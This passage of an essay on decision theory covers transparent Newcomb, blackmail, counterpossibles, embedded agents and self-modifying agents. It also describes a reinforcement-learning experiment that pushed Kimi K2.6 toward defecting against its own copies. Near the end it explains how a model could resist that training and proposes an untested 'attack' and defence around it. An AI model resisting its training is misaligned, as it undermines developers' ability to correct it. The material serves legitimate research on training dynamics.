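Functional decision theory agrees with causal decision theory on these problems, but it disagrees with both causal and evidential decision theory when the agent has already seen what the predictor did. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, a functional agent who sees the million still takes only that box, because she takes the predictor to have modelled how she would respond to seeing it full. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an agent whose policy is to take one box on seeing the million earns $990,010 on average, while an agent whose policy is to take both earns $11,000.

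Functional decision theory treats blackmail similarly. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000. Publication would cost her $1,000,000. He starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay once it is running. A functional agent reasons that if her procedure refused, he would probably never have started it. If he wrongly threatens a fraction e of the people who would refuse, they lose $1,000,000e on average, so she refuses when e is below 0.1 percent.

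| Case | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | Take both | Take both | Take one |
| Blackmail by a near-perfect predictor | Pay | Pay | Refuse |

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls such recommendations insane. He argues that if someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, she should pay. She is already being blackmailed, so it doesn't matter that people who refuse to pay rarely are. If ruin costs her $1,000,000, functional decision theory recommends refusing only when the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. This makes her situation extremely rare, but she still faces ruin if she refuses.

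A commenter under the post replied that if the blackmailer never makes mistakes, an agent who would refuse can't receive the threat. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, dxu, argued that the agent reading the threat might be only a hypothetical version of herself whom the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

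If the blackmailer predicts by running a copy of the agent, dxu's idea becomes a question of self-locating belief, because even a causal agent has to consider whether she is the copy. If she is the copy, refusing saves her real counterpart $1,000. If she is real, refusing costs her $999,000 more than paying. She should therefore refuse only if she is more than 99.9 percent confident that she is the copy. An agent who expects to refuse has that confidence, because only copies of her ever see the threat. An agent who expects to pay thinks she is equally likely to be real or a copy, so she pays. Both expectations are stable, and causal decision theory alone doesn't favour the expectation of refusing, even though it costs less.

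Defenders of functional decision theory can also point to bets that benefit only agents who would pay if they lost. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, but she will pay only if she predicts that the agent would pay after losing. An agent who would pay gains 50 cents per toss on average, while one who would refuse, seeing no further benefit in paying once the coin has landed, gains nothing.

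In Schwarz's Procreation example, a man is deciding whether to have children, with no blackmail or predictor involved. He knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against children, he would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable existence to none, so the theory tells him to have children. One commenter objected that the man's earlier ancestors must all have reasoned the same way, so the chain could never have begun. Schwarz replied that he had assumed only that the son's choice probably matches his father's. It is hard to accept functional decision theory's answer in the transparent-box case and reject it here, because the son is as certain that he exists as the other agent is that the million is there.

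Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than the theory they follow. In his prisoner's dilemma, Twinky and her clone get one year each if both stay silent and five each if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose Twinky cares equally about both sentences. If her clone stays silent, the total is 2 years if Twinky is silent too and 10 if she confesses. If her clone confesses, the total is 10 either way. A causal agent can then stay silent. But caring about the other player doesn't help with the robots or Button, because the two always receive the same amount in those cases.

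### What if the program had given a different answer?

An agent who follows functional decision theory has to ask what would follow if her procedure returned B. If the procedure is a fixed program that returns A on these inputs, supposing that it returns B is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 = 3,159. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Pearl's methods can recover a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no similar method for working out what depends on a function's output. They say this may be the theory's largest open problem, but they think it is technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

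Schwarz doubts that the mathematicians' practice helps. When they suppose there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and conclude that the supposition was wrong. By that standard, if the agent's procedure returned something it doesn't return, the opaque box would be empty, hold a million and contain a round square. He also asks how much else to hold fixed. The rule that sends a robot into A also requires a person to push in Button. If we suppose the rule had returned B for the robots, it isn't clear whether it would still require people to push.

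Kocurek, though a causal decision theorist, defends functional decision theory on this point in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. The phrase "my decision procedure" can mean whichever procedure the agent happens to have, just as "the tallest person in the room" can mean whoever happens to be tallest. The agent could have had a different procedure, and that procedure might have returned B. Kocurek thinks this is usually the right reading because most people don't know exactly what procedure they use.

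Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal and thought it led back to the same difficulty. If a robot imagines running a different program, it still has to decide whether its copy would be running that program too. If an engineer installed one program in both robots, she would presumably have installed the other program in both as well. But if two strangers wrote identical programs by chance, imagining a change to one program gives no reason to imagine a change to the other.

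Kocurek accepts that the difficulty remains for an artificial agent that knows its own code, but thinks it is solvable. One could treat an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's symbols mean, while the theorist describing the agent keeps using ordinary logic. The agent's probabilities can then obey the usual rules, which answers Schwarz's further worry that they would become incoherent. Kocurek doesn't claim this is a complete theory.

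Experience may not provide the missing information either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* concerns agents that use a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time. One obstacle is that an agent never observes the results of acts it doesn't take. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10 and wrongly believes that taking the $10 would turn out badly. It takes the $5 every time, so it never learns that it was wrong.

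### When is another program the same one?

The cases so far have involved exact copies. "Cheating Death in Damascus" also covers a twin who runs only a close approximation of the agent's program, but leaves how to measure similarity to future work.

What functional decision theory recommends depends on s, the probability that the other party's choice would change with the output of the agent's procedure. If it wouldn't change, the other party does whatever the agent currently expects. A robot that expects both to take A values A at 1 and B at 2(1 − s), so A is stable only if s is above one half. Below that, the functional robot has no stable choice, just like the causal one, so we can't tell whether the theory solves the robots' problem without knowing whether s is above one half. In Button, pushing is stable when s is above about 8 percent, and in the prisoner's dilemma between twins, cooperation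 is better when s is above 0.1 percent.

Similarity also complicates claims that one theory outperforms another. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a host who keeps a copy of Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who does what the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl, a causal decision theorist, might win. They think it would be fairer to compare her results with Carl's in a game that punishes players for matching a copy of Carl, but they have no general method for translating one game into the other. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse 2021) shows how to construct a problem case against any decision theory. One response is to deny that agents with different theories face equivalent problems in such cases. Skalse notes that this would also affect the usual comparisons in Newcomb's problem.

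*Problematic Problems for TDT* discusses a predictor who simulates an agent running timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. The theory doesn't specify a single program, so it isn't clear which one the predictor is running. If she publishes the code, other agents can outperform that version in a problem she has built around it. Defenders can call the problem unfair, but the post points out that causalists say the same about Newcomb's problem.

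### Games that differ only in their labels

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* discusses theories that reason from the fact that the players are the same. It uses two games in which each player says heads or tails. Both players get 1 point if their answers match in the first game, or if their answers differ in the second. An agent playing against an exact copy of herself always gets the point in the first game. In the second, she gets it half the time if the two can toss separate coins, and never if they can't.

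Yet swapping the names of one player's options turns one game into the other, and in classical game theory, renaming options doesn't change the analysis. A theory that reasons from the players choosing the same act gives different results for the two games, because it depends on which of their acts count as the same.

The robots show that the labels can correspond to something physical. Suppose an engineer swaps the corridor names on one robot's map. The programs are still identical and both return "A", but one robot now drives into corridor A and the other into corridor B, and they get 2 points each. The robots differ in how each program's output is connected to the wheels, which an ordinary payoff table doesn't show. If two people describe their options in different languages, there may be no fact about which acts are the same.

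A commenter who works on distributed computing thought the result unsurprising. In that field, getting identical processes to agree and getting them to differ are separate problems. Two processes that can exchange messages can make themselves differ by each tossing a coin n times and comparing the results, which differ with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. With ten tosses each, two robots could take different corridors more than 99.9 percent of the time. Even robots that follow causal decision theory would keep to the plan, since each does best in A if the other goes to B. But the tosses must be independent, because exact copies would otherwise send each other identical messages, like the duplicates on the telephone.

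### When the agent can simulate its predictor

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power hurts an agent that follows updateless decision theory, a close relative of functional decision theory. The predictor reasons in general terms about the agent's decision theory and computing power, without simulating the agent in detail. The agent has a far more powerful computer, so it simulates her and learns her prediction. It then assigns that prediction a probability of 1 whichever act it conditions on, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can foresee this without running a simulation, so she leaves the opaque box empty.

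Vladimir Slepnev's model shows what goes wrong. The agent looks for proofs that an act leads to a certain payoff, starting with the largest payoff, and takes the first act for which it finds one. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. The available axiom systems are Peano arithmetic, which covers the whole numbers, and the stronger set theory ZFC, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is reliable.

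If the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and the agent uses ZFC, the agent can prove that the prediction will match its act. It finds a proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. Suppose instead that the predictor uses ZFC and the agent uses Peano arithmetic, with a limit on the length of the predictor's proofs but not the agent's. The agent can then run through the predictor's whole search and learn whether the box is full, but it can't prove that the predictor's methods are reliable. Whether the box is full or empty, the agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. The predictor can prove that the agent will take both, so it leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

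One could defend the agent's choice in the second version, since the agent cannot prove from its own axioms that the prediction is right. But an agent with less time to compute might have taken one box and found the million.

Under functional decision theory, an agent who can see a full box should choose as though she might not have seen it. This is harder to do with a fact that she has calculated. "Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory" lists this as its other obstacle, calling it "no updatelessness for computations". The agent could decline to run the simulation, but she would have to recognise, before calculating anything, whether the result would reveal the prediction.

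## Why does this matter for agents that are part of the world they model?

Most research on artificial intelligence treats the agent as separate from its environment. The agent sends out acts and receives observations, and the environment contains no other information about it. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call this the dualistic model, and think it accurate for a program that plays chess or video games. But a robot is an embedded agent, because its program runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. Other parts of that world may contain information about the robot, including a full copy of its code, so it can encounter what Everitt and colleagues call "echoes" of its own decision making.

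In the dualistic model, each act has a single set of probabilities for what follows, so causal and evidential decision theory recommend the same acts. An embedded agent also has to consider a hidden state, made up of facts about the world and its own workings that it can't observe. This state can influence both the agent's act and the outcome. It plays much the same role as Lewis's dependency hypothesis K, so the theories differ on whether the agent should change its probabilities for the hidden state based on the act it is considering. When the agent faces an exact copy, the hidden state includes the program they both run.

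### A world that runs the agent twice

A short program can represent the whole world of the two robots in the corridors:

```
world():
    x = agent(situation)
    y = agent(situation)
    return points(x, y)
```

Here points(x, y) is each robot's score, which is 1 if both take A, 0 if both take B, and 2 if they take different corridors. Whatever deterministic code the agent has, world() returns either 1 or 0, never 2.

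A causal agent that expects to take A, and is considering B instead, in effect runs a different program:

```
imagined_world():
    x = B
    y = A
    return points(x, y)
```

This returns 2. The agent has replaced one call to its code with an act it can freely choose, and the other with a fixed fact about its surroundings. The resulting model correctly describes a world in which a cosmic ray changes one robot's command on its way to the wheels, but it is wrong about what happens when the code returns B.

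The gap grows with the number of calls. If the world calls the agent ten times and there are two options, there are 1,024 combinations of acts on paper, but only two can occur. Suppose each of ten copies can pay 1 point to give every other copy 2 points. If the code returns "pay", each copy gets 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 points, and if it returns "keep", each gets nothing. The causal calculation holds the other nine copies' acts fixed, so by that calculation paying loses a point.

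A causalist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the imagined program describes what this one act would change and isn't a forecast. The advice then depends on where we draw the boundary around the agent. Suppose an engineer replaces the second line of world() with y = x, so that one computer runs the code once and sends the answer to both robots. The agent's act now causes both movements, so causal decision theory recommends A, which is worth 1 point rather than 0. The new program always returns what the old one did, and some compilers make such changes automatically to save time.

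Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that the causal formula needs a causal diagram in which the agent's act is a single node that can be set by hand. But in an accurate description of a machine, the act results from many transistors, and the agent may be spread over several computers. The boundary between an agent and its environment can also be blurred. In their example, an evolutionary search that other researchers had set up to design an oscillating circuit instead turned the circuit tracks on its motherboard into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

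Soares and Fallenstein also argue that imperfect copies create much the same problem. In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperation has the higher evidential value if the two choose alike more than three quarters of the time, so the copy, like Newcomb's predictor, doesn't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an artificial agent could face this game against its own programmers, who know its inner workings well enough to predict it.

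### Can a causal agent rewrite itself?

A causal agent that can edit its own code may be able to avoid mutual defection. If it foresees a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that someone will make tomorrow, it can rewrite itself today. Both players will run the new code, so today's change causes both of their later choices. Each player will earn 2 points if the code cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the agent installs code that cooperates.

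The calculation changes once the copy exists. Soares and Fallenstein agree that if a programmer can alter one of the two agents after the copying, she should make it defect, because she can change one without changing the other. But if the agent rewrites itself, its copy is considering the same change at the same time. Each treats the other's new code as something it can't affect, so each rewrites itself to defect and they get 1 point each.

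A causal agent that rewrites itself can therefore treat identical programs differently. Suppose an engineer copies an agent on Monday, both rewrite themselves on Tuesday, and the engineer copies one of them again on Wednesday. All three may run the same code. Yet the agent that was copied on Wednesday cooperates with its new copy, because its rewriting on Tuesday affected that copy, and defects against its Monday twin, which its rewriting did not affect. It has to keep a record of when each copy was made to know how to treat it.

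Rewriting their own code doesn't give the two robots a stable choice if they do it too late. Before the copying, an agent could install a rule that picks the corridor by serial number, and each copy would later collect 2 points. After the copying, if neither robot has seen its number yet and each must install a definite corridor, choosing which corridor to install poses the same problem as choosing which one to take.

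The same limit applies to predictors who work from an old copy, such as a blackmailer who threatens only agents he expects to pay. A causal agent that expects him to copy its code next month has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it will refuse to pay. If he copied the code last month, the agent regards his prediction as settled and keeps its policy of paying.

Self-modification is therefore most useful to an agent that thinks of it before being copied. Developers often run many instances of a language model from one set of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so the copies exist before any of them can propose a change.

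### Training a language model against itself

Developers can also shape how a model treats its copies, perhaps without meaning to. In August 2026, an experiment with Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, tested whether games against copies would make the model more favorable to causal decision theory. The experimenters used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely.

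They wrote 32 prompts, each describing a prisoner's dilemma between the model and another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. In one, two vendors at a fair each decided whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, each instance wrote a haiku, and the scores depended only on whether each haiku mentioned a river. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. A lone cooperator lost 1 point, and a lone defector gained 2, or 10 in some prompts. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner" and "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

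At each step of training, Kimi wrote 16 answers to a prompt. The grader gave each answer the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. Training then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it. With a prize of 2 for lone defection, the grades come out as follows:

| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
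|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 0.94 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 8 | −0.07 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

A defector's grade is always about 1.13 points above a cooperator's. One point comes from defecting, which gains that much against any fixed opponent. The rest arises because no answer is paired with itself, so a defector meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does. A defector therefore never scores below the group's average, but that average falls towards zero as defection spreads.

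The grading makes the same substitution as imagined_world(). It varies one answer and holds the other 15 fixed, although one set of weights produced all 16. If Kimi cooperates with probability p, two independent instances playing each other average p points each, so raising p by 0.1 raises each instance's average by 0.1 points. But against opponents whose behaviour stays fixed, cooperating always earns 1 point less than defecting. Training uses this second comparison, so it pushes p down.

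The experimenters stopped after 70 steps, when the training had converged. They published Kimi's reasoning about the fair at three stages. At the first step, it began with the dominance argument, then decided that it was in effect choosing for both vendors, and held its price. It held its price again at step 35. At step 70, it still noted that the other vendor was the same model, but concluded that slashing its price was better whatever the other did.

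Kimi's stated views also changed after training. When the experimenters asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, it named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as before. It also called cooperation with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 trials, up from none. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 of their trials.

The experimenters also used DTBench, a set of test questions about decision theory that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. For 130 of the questions, an answer can be classified as agreeing with evidential decision theory, causal decision theory, both or neither. After training, 24 of Kimi's answers changed from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and 2 changed the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies.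 Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts and 3 were abstract.

The change therefore reached well beyond the game Kimi had practised, but it may not be a change of conviction. Texts about the prisoner's dilemma often link defection with causal decision theory, so a model that has learned to defect might name that theory by association. Kimi's answers were also inconsistent. When the experimenters asked whether an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperation recommends irrational behaviour in the twins' game, it answered no in all 20 trials, both before and after training.

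The experimenters claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple setting and a grading method that made the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that developers will train commercial models on games that mirror the twins' dilemma so directly. Other training with several agents might push models towards causal reasoning less consistently, though there could be far more of that training. Developers might also easily override the effect with further training. The experimenters have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

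There are theoretical reasons to expect something similar elsewhere. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that some reinforcement learners can settle only on behaviour characteristic of causal decision theory. Their result covers agents that learn a value for each act and explore enough, in settings where the agent's policy affects its rewards other than through its acts, such as through a copy or a predictor. Kimi's training adjusted the model's answers directly instead of learning a value for each act, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

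### What an instance's own choice tells it

It isn't obvious that an evidential reasoner should cooperate in Kimi's games either. Two instances share their probabilities but draw their answers separately, so one instance's choice is only partial evidence about the other's. Let x be the probability that the other cooperates if this one does, and y the probability that the other cooperates if this one defects. With a prize of 2 for lone defection,

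V(cooperate) = x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1

V(defect) = 2y

Under the evidential formula, cooperation is better only if x exceeds y by more than one half. If Kimi knows that its weights make it either always cooperate or always defect, x is 1 and y is 0, so it should cooperate. If it considers every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, x is 2/3 and y is 1/3, so it should defect. If it has measured its own rate exactly, it learns nothing new about the other instance from its own choice, so x equals y and it should again defect.

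A model could avoid this by asking which policy it would selfishly want every instance in its position to follow. Here that policy is to always cooperate, since the average score is p. The experimenters point out that such a model would also resist their training, because it would never produce a defecting answer for the grader to reinforce.

They describe how someone could defeat this safeguard by raising the prize for lone defection from 2 points to 4. The average score becomes

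p² + (4 − 1)p(1 − p) = 3p − 2p²,

which is highest when p is three quarters. A quarter of the model's answers should then defect, and training would reinforce them until the model always defected. The experimenters suggest giving the model a tool that generates random numbers. If every instance used the tool and obeyed the result, there would be no disobedient answers for training to favour. They haven't tested either the attack or the defence.

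### Agents that discover they are facing a copy

The agents discussed so far know from the start that they face a copy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to work this out. Such an agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each of which specifies how the agent and everything else behave. It revises these probabilities after each observation and each of its own actions. When it considers cooperating, it assigns more probability to universes in which its own program cooperates, and to cooperation by any copy.

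This is evidential reasoning. An embedded causal agent can also learn from its past acts, as Everitt and colleagues note, but it doesn't count the act it is now considering as evidence.

In the main example, two agents play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, with the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 that Soares and Fallenstein use, and each cares only about the current round. They run the same deterministic code but don't know it. Each begins with a probability α that the other is a copy, and otherwise supposes that someone has drawn the other's policy at random from a long list. Let b be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, and c the probability that an unrelated opponent would cooperate in this round. Then

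V(cooperate) = 2b + 2(1 − b)c

V(defect) = 1 + 2(1 − b)c

The difference is 2b − 1, so the agent should cooperate if it thinks the other agent is more likely than not to be a copy, whatever it believes about strangers.

If b starts below one half, both agents defect. Every round in which they match is evidence that they are copies, because a stranger would sometimes have done something else. After k rounds of joint defection,

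b = α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ),

where mₖ is the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected k times in a row against a defector. Suppose 5 percent of policies always defect and half of the remaining ones drop out each round, so that mₖ = 0.05 + 0.95/2ᵏ. An agent that starts with α at 10 percent reaches b = 0.504 after four rounds, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. An agent that starts at 4 percent never gets above 0.46, so the two defect forever. The dividing line here is about 4.8 percent.

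The same reasoning helps the two robots if they meet every day. Once their collisions lead each to think it more likely than not that the other is a copy, A has the higher evidential value whatever a stranger would do, so both stay in A and score 1 point each. A causal robot could learn the same thing from the collisions, but it would still want to leave A whenever it was confident that it would take A.

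Meulemans and colleagues prove a more general result about repeated games in which everyone sees everyone's acts. If each agent gives some probability to the universe it is actually in and never completely rules out any act, the agents' play approaches what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens. The first condition is hard to meet because the actual universe contains agents who are reasoning about one another. The paper shows two ways to meet it, one that extends reflective oracles and one that uses a new construction.

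Two copies that always defect can also be in such an equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. If the agents treat their own policies as unrelated to anyone else's, the result reduces to an older one, in which play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Whether copies cooperate therefore depends on the beliefs they start with.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that these beliefs should favour copies, because simpler universes should be given more probability and a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. A copy is therefore more probable than any particular stranger of similar complexity. But there are many possible strangers, and their probabilities add up, so this argument alone doesn't show that α is large.

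The paper doesn't offer an independent case against causal decision theory either. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it gives agents new ways to reach cooperation, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent causal interventions.

They also have to say what a copy would do if the agent did something it is certain not to do. Once an agent is sure that it will cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined. They therefore imagine that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, the other player defects whenever the agent does. They assume the same when ε is zero, which makes cooperation the best choice. If the probability ε were instead given to the agent defecting alone, defecting would appear to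 earn 3 points rather than 1, and cooperation would no longer be best. The first assumption matches what exact copies can do, since they run the same program, but a causalist would use the second because it changes only the agent's own act.
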